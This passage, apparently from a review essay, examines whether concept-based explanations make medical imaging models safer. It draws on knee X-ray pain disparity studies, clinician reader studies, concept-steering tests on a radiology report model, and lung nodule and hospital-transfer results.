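| Study | Clinicians' part in the review | Test of the revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, kidney injury | One anaesthesiologist on the team | Later patients at the same centre |
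| Feng and colleagues, head injury | One emergency clinician on the team | Same two campuses, no later period |
| DeGrave and colleagues | Two dermatologists described image changes | No revised model |
| Wang and colleagues | None mentioned in the abstract | Comparison with other methods |
| Harmanani and colleagues | One radiologist scored explanations | Cross-validation on public datasets |
| *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* | Clinicians' rules selected observations | Held-out patients from one public dataset |

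None of these tests followed patients prospectively, and Feng and colleagues say that their models need such a test before clinical use.

Even careful reviewers can report only what they notice and can describe. DeGrave gives the example of networks that can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, a task ophthalmologists find difficult. Researchers later designed measurable retinal features to explain this, but the features accounted for only part of the networks' performance. A skin classifier might likewise use a pattern that two dermatologists comparing images could miss or have no word for.

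The dermatologists' descriptions could at least help estimate how much of the classifier's output remains unexplained. The dermatologists could score each named attribute on a new set of real images, and researchers could then fit a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from those scores. If the named attributes predicted most of the variation in the output, unnamed features would probably have little separate influence on those images. If they predicted only half, either the scores were unreliable or the classifier was using something the dermatologists hadn't described. Having each dermatologist score some images twice would help tell these explanations apart.

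## Outcome data and reader studies on whether coverage makes a model safer

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model using knee X-rays from patients who also rated their own pain. Because the ratings come from patients, they can be used to check whether an expert list of findings is missing anything, which the list alone can't show. The results suggest that the findings radiologists grade leave out something related to pain, and that the omission affects Black patients most.

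### One set of knee X-rays, two targets

Koh and colleagues trained their model to predict a slightly simplified Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the standard measure of how severe osteoarthritis looks on an X-ray. Radiologists base the grade on the same findings that the model uses as concepts, so for this target the concepts cover what radiologists look for almost by definition.

The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* traces the grade to a group of white patients in the 1950s. A team led by Emma Pierson, who also worked on the concept bottleneck paper, investigated whether the grade misses causes of pain in other people. In a 2021 study, they trained a network without a bottleneck to predict pain from X-rays from the same research project, the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The pain score comes from a questionnaire and runs from 0 to 100,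 and lower scores mean worse pain.

Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average than other patients, nearly all of whom were white. Adjusting for the Kellgren–Lawrence grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of the original gap. Adjusting for the network's prediction instead reduced it to 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43%, or 4.7 times as much (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). The team made the same calculation for income and education. All the figures come from 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not used to train the network.

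| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Share the grade accounts for (95% interval) | Share the network accounts for (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% (3% to 16%) | 43% (33% to 56%) |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% (5% to 29%) | 32% (18% to 50%) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% (−1% to 18%) | 30% (18% to 44%) |

The grade explains 10% of the variation in pain scores and the network explains 16%, so the grade recovers about 62% of the network's predictive power. But the grade accounts for only about a fifth as much of the racial gap as the network does. Predictive completeness averages over patients, so it can hide an omission that mostly affects one group.

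### Full coverage of an incomplete vocabulary

A concept bottleneck model gives the same prediction for any two knees with the same concept scores. Retraining Koh and colleagues' model to predict pain would let it weight the ten findings differently, but it still couldn't distinguish a painful knee from a painless one with the same scores. A developer who compared the model's concepts with the radiologists' list would find nothing missing, because that list lacks the same information.

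Pierson's team checked whether their network had only found a better way to combine known findings. They adjusted for the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had scored, including bone spurs, cysts and hardening of the bone. Each extra point in the network's prediction was associated with a reported pain score 0.94 points higher before the adjustment and 0.95 points higher after it (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.10). The 19 known features explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, so the remaining 27% apparently includes something related to pain.

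Missing scores weaken this check. Apart from joint space narrowing, radiologists had scored the 18 features only for participants who developed osteoarthritis in at least one knee, and the team entered zero for everyone else. A small bone spur in an unscored knee would therefore look like something missing from the vocabulary, even though radiologists have a name for it and just hadn't recorded it. Having radiologists score those X-rays would show how much this affects the result.

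A comparison with MRI makes the objection less convincing. For 22% of the observations, radiologists had also scored MRI scans for damage to the bone marrow, cartilage and meniscus. These scores accounted for 2% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions from X-rays of the same patients accounted for 52%. So a second, more detailed set of expert concepts, applied to better images, also left most of the gap unexplained. However, the team reduced the MRI scores to ten yes-or-no variables, which may have removed useful detail.

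Heat maps showed that the network's predictions depended mainly on the area around the joint space, but the team could not determine which features of the knee it was using. A developer therefore wouldn't know which finding to add to a concept list, even though there is good evidence that one is missing.

### Other explanations for the knee result

According to Stanford HAI, the researchers wanted a definitive answer to whether factors outside the knee, such as stress, explain the racial gap in pain. Their result does not fully settle the question, because more than half of the gap remains after adjusting for the network's prediction, and 84% of the variation in pain is unexplained. Outside factors could still be responsible for much of both.

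The network may also have used shortcuts. Dartmouth Health describes models trained on knee X-rays from the same project that "predicted" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, although a knee X-ray can't show what someone eats or drinks. One of the researchers told Healthcare in Europe that the problem goes beyond clues to race or gender, and that the algorithm could learn the year an X-ray was taken. The same clues are available to a network trained to predict pain.

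Pierson's team tested several shortcuts of this kind. After they adjusted for race, income and education, a one-point difference in the prediction was still associated with a 0.83-point difference in reported pain. When they adjusted for the recruitment site, the visit, body mass index, age, sex and several other characteristics, the associated difference was 0.77 points. They also trained the network on four of the project's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. Its predictions accounted for an average of 31% of the racial gap at the unseen site, compared with 7% for the grade.

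These checks show that the network isn't relying on such clues alone, but it could be combining them with real signs of damage. This matters because a prediction that reflects race will reduce the measured racial gap even if it contains no information about the knee. In the extreme case, a prediction that was simply 10.6 points lower for every Black patient would account for the whole gap.

The most informative evidence on this comes from a network the team trained without any Black patients. Its predictions accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. It had no Black patients' pain scores to learn from, so it could hardly have learned to link signs of being Black with worse pain. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients accounted for 4.9 times as much of the gap as the grade did, on average. The team attributes this increase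 to types of damage that are more common in Black patients, but some of it could come from the networks learning to recognise race. The published tests don't fully separate the two explanations.

Among patients who started with the same pain, those whose predictions were one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at the project's follow-up visits. The team also simulated a rule that makes patients with severe pain eligible for knee replacement if their X-ray shows severe disease. Using the network's measure of severity instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The team calls this analysis speculative, since nobody knows whether the additional patients would have benefited from surgery.

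### Clinicians deciding with and without explanations

A fuller concept list may not help clinicians make better decisions, even if the current one is known to be incomplete. Testing whether it does requires a reader study, in which clinicians diagnose the same kinds of cases with and without a model's explanations.

Some of the newest studies have clinicians rate a system's output without measuring how it changes their decisions. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Harrison.ai model that drafts radiology reports, and cites a 2025 independent evaluation of the model's predecessor. Participants judged the predecessor's reports clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time and radiologists' reports 79.6% of the time. These ratings concern whole reports, so they don't show whether an explanation would have helped a radiologist notice an error.

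Chanda and colleagues (2024) measured decisions more directly in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. In the study, 116 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions as melanoma or a harmless mole, first without help, then with a model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation that named and located familiar signs of melanoma. The model's diagnosis made the dermatologists more accurate. Adding the explanation did not significantly improve their accuracy further, but it did increase their confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the model.

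Accuracy, confidence and trust need to be measured separately, as in this invented example. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 lesions correctly, and clinicians accept or reject each answer. There are only two possible diagnoses, so rejecting a wrong answer leads to the right one.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
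| Correct final diagnoses, out of 100 | 76 | 76 |

Accuracy is 76% with or without explanations, but when the clinicians see explanations, they accept more of the model's answers and catch only 4 of its 20 errors instead of 12. A study that reported only accuracy and trust would miss this drop. The melanoma results don't show a similar drop, but equal accuracy and higher trust don't rule one out.

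In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum Using Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), Alina Barnett and her colleagues tested a prototype-based model for EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The model sorts recordings from critically ill patients into seizures and other patterns, and shows similar recordings from earlier patients as its explanation. Eight medical professionals classified recordings more accurately with the model's help than without it.

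This result is more encouraging than the one for melanoma, but the study compared help with no help, so the improvement could have come from the model's answers, its examples or both. The melanoma study instead gave dermatologists the model's diagnosis with and without the explanation, and the gain in accuracy came mostly from the diagnosis.

Neither study had participants use two versions of a model that differed only in how many relevant findings their explanations included, so the results can't show whether a fuller concept set makes clinicians safer. Skirzyński and colleagues did remove foot shape from a concept list in their robot benchmark, but a simulated expert made the corrections.

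A reader study of coverage could keep the model's diagnoses the same and change only the explanations. One group of clinicians would see every relevant concept, and another would see the same display without one of them, such as the margin of a mass. Some cases would need to be ones where the margin decides the diagnosis and the model is wrong. If the second group missed more of those errors, coverage would have made a measurable difference. If they noticed the margin on the image anyway, a missing concept would matter less than the coverage score suggests. A second version would also remove the concept from the model, to measure the effect on its diagnoses.

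### Detecting a concept in every patient group

A concept on the list helps a patient only if the model can detect it in patients like them. Developers usually report an average over the whole test set, as Koh and colleagues did for the knee findings. If a model detected bone spurs correctly in only 60% of Black patients' knees but in 90% of other patients' knees, and Black patients made up 16% of the test set, the average would still be about 85%. Coverage would be the same for both groups because the concept is on the list.

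High average accuracy can mask poor results in a recent lung cancer model, though the example concerns types of finding, not groups of patients. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to score eight attributes that radiologists use to describe lung nodules on CT, including spiculation, margin and calcification. The network identified the type of calcification correctly in 90% of test nodules, but its accuracy was only 45% when every type counted equally, because one or two common types dominated the 90% figure. For internal structure, accuracy was 100%, but only one of the four possible types occurred in the test set.

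In the knee study, leaving Black patients out of the training data roughly halved the network's advantage over the grade in accounting for the racial gap in pain. That network predicted pain rather than named concepts, but a concept detector could have the same problem. To find out, a developer would have to measure the detector's accuracy on each concept within each patient group, with enough annotated cases per group for a reliable comparison.

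### Encoding a finding without using it

Mall and colleagues distinguish between findings that a model encodes and findings that it uses. A model encodes a finding if a simple classifier can detect it from the model's internal numbers. It uses the finding if changing those numbers changes the model's answer. A coverage score based on what a classifier can detect would count an encoded finding whether or not the model uses it.

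The lung nodule model encodes its concepts but barely uses them. Ali and colleagues gave it a side channel of unnamed image features alongside the eight attributes. When they altered only the attribute values, the predicted probability of cancer hardly changed, and no nodule's predicted class switched between benign and malignant.

The attributes contain diagnostic information, since a version of the model that used only these concepts did reasonably well, though worse than the full model on several measures. A version that used only the unnamed features performed about as well as the full model, so using the concepts as well added little. Training the model to predict the concepts still seemed to improve the unnamed features, since accuracy on validation cases fell when the researchers left out this training. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts have little direct effect on the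 diagnosis and prefer to call the model "concept-guided".

Harrison.Rad 1.5 has no fixed concept set, so Mall and colleagues looked for findings inside the network. For each of 17 chest findings and 24 bone and joint findings, they averaged the network's internal numbers over cases with the finding and over cases without it. They used the difference between the two averages as a direction for that finding and scored new cases by how far they lay along it. These scores separated cases with the finding from those without it, with an average AUROC of 0.87 for chest findings and 0.90 for bone and joint findings.

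They then tested whether the model used these directions. In cases without a given finding, they added the finding's direction to the network's internal numbers or subtracted it, and measured the change in the score for the first part of the finding's name. If the model uses the direction, adding it should raise this score, making the model more likely to write the name, and subtracting it should lower the score. Both happened for eight of the 17 chest findings and 11 of the 24 bone and joint findings.

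| Finding | AUROC for detecting it | Score change when subtracted | Score change when added | Score change when added at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.83 | −4.32 | +1.36 | +1.39 |
| Fracture | 0.80 | −8.86 | +1.54 | +1.52 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.78 | −2.01 | −3.20 | −4.95 |
| Bone cyst | 0.99 | −4.40 | −7.39 | −7.44 |

Findings that were easy to detect did not always show an effect in both directions. Bone cysts were among the easiest to detect, but adding their direction made the model less likely to name them. Fracture passed both tests despite having one of the lowest AUROCs.

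Subtracting the direction lowered the score for all 41 findings, and Mall and colleagues conclude that every direction is dependable at least for detecting and suppressing its finding. This seems too generous, because for 21 of the findings the score fell whether they added or subtracted the direction, as one might expect if any large disturbance made the model less likely to write that word. Repeating the test with random directions of the same size would show how much of the drop is specific to the finding. The researchers also measured only the score for part of a word, and they advise checking the reports themselves before relying on the directions to induce a finding.

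### Performance at another hospital

Coverage depends on a list of concepts that stays the same when a model moves to another hospital, but the model's performance can change a great deal. The lung nodule model had an AUROC of 0.94 on patients from the dataset used to develop it and 0.79 on a separate public dataset, LNDb. Its sensitivity fell from 87% to 64%, so it missed 27 of the 74 malignant nodules in LNDb. Its accuracy there was 80%, lower than the 86% it would have achieved by calling every nodule benign.

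The labels may account for some of the decline. In both datasets, "malignant" means that radiologists rated the nodule as probably cancerous, and pathologists had not necessarily confirmed it. Of the 27 nodules the model missed, 24 had an average rating exactly at the cut-off for "malignant" and 20 had been rated by only one radiologist. Some of the missed nodules may not have been cancers.

This model hardly used the concepts, so the decline doesn't show that concepts transfer badly. A fairer test would use the LNDb nodules to compare the version that used only concepts with the one that used only unnamed features. The published comparison of those versions used validation cases from the development dataset.

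Some evidence suggests that a bottleneck can help with changes of this kind. Koh and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. An ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept models. Concepts such as wing colour are shared by many species and so appear against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting them. But Koh and colleagues don't expect every concept set to have this effect.

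Hospital equipment can also affect how well a model detects concepts. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. AUROC fell by 0.05 on average when researchers tested models on data that differed in scanner manufacturer or in the use of a coil placed inside the body. A concept detector trained on one manufacturer's images could lose accuracy in the same way, and clinicians would not be able to tell from the concept names on the screen.

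### Trust in an explanation that looks right

A model's explanation can look right even when its diagnosis is wrong. Mall and colleagues tested whether the regions that influenced Harrison.Rad 1.5's answers fell within the areas radiologists had marked. On one set of chest X-rays, they did in 90.2% of cases, but the model's answer was correct in only 61.2%. At least 29% of cases must therefore have combined the right region with a wrong answer.

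Mall and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model's answers are grounded in the image, because it focuses on the right part of the image even when its conclusion is wrong. For a radiologist using the system, the same result is a reason for caution, because a highlight over the correct part of the lung would make a wrong answer look more convincing.

Named concepts could have a similar effect. A list that contains "irregular shape" and "spiculated margin" resembles a radiologist's own reasoning, so a clinician may trust it without checking whether the model detected the features correctly or used them. Borra and colleagues argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that clinicians should trust a system more when it is more likely to be right. Average trust scores can't show whether this happens, so researchers would have to report separately how often clinicians accept correct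 answers and how often they accept incorrect ones, as in the invented melanoma example.

### Can clinicians see and correct the errors?

Those who favour concept models can accept most of these problems and still prefer a named list of concepts to an ordinary network. On this view, even an incomplete list is safer than none, because a clinician can correct a wrong concept score, whereas an ordinary network shows only its final answer.

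The knee data provide some support for this. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted concepts with the radiologists' values, the typical error fell from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. They suggest that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either one alone, but say that showing this would require careful studies with people.

Correction was easier in their experiment than it would be in a clinic, because a program supplied the recorded value for each concept. No one had to notice a wrong score or decide what it should have been. The recorded values mostly came from a single radiologist. Since the grade largely summarises the concepts, correcting them should bring the prediction closer to the grade. The results of Pierson's team suggest that correction would have limited benefit for predicting the patient's pain, especially for Black patients.

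Training also affects whether corrections help. When Koh and colleagues trained one version of their model with much more weight on the diagnosis than on the concepts, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error. Leakage would explain this. Corrections also helped less when the final predictor was a single layer of weights instead of a small network, even though the two were about equally accurate before correction. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. This is a drawback for clinical use because a single layer of weights is the easiest kind of predictor for a clinician to follow.

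A displayed concept can be useful even if correcting it has no effect. In the lung nodule model, the average concept error was 0.182 for misclassified nodules and 0.130 for correctly classified ones, so a radiologist who notices that several attributes are wrong has some reason to doubt the diagnosis. The difference is modest, and Ali and colleagues measured it by comparing the attributes with existing annotations. They did not ask radiologists to spot the errors.

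Developers can also use a list of named concepts to find faults before a model reaches the clinic. Han and colleagues used one to discover that CLEAR was using atelectasis as a shortcut for an enlarged cardiomediastinum. Networks without concept lists can also be examined, but it is harder. DeGrave and colleagues found questionable features in five such skin classifiers, but the work took two dermatologists about 24 hours each.

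The argument that errors are visible and correctable is weakest for missing concepts, because they have no score on the screen. In the knee study, an ordinary network revealed the omission by predicting an outcome the radiologists hadn't graded. A developer could check a concept model the same way, by training an unrestricted network on the outcome that matters to patients and comparing the two models' errors within each patient group, not just on average. If the unrestricted network did much better for one group, clinicians could review the cases on which the models disagreed to look for a missing finding or a shortcut.
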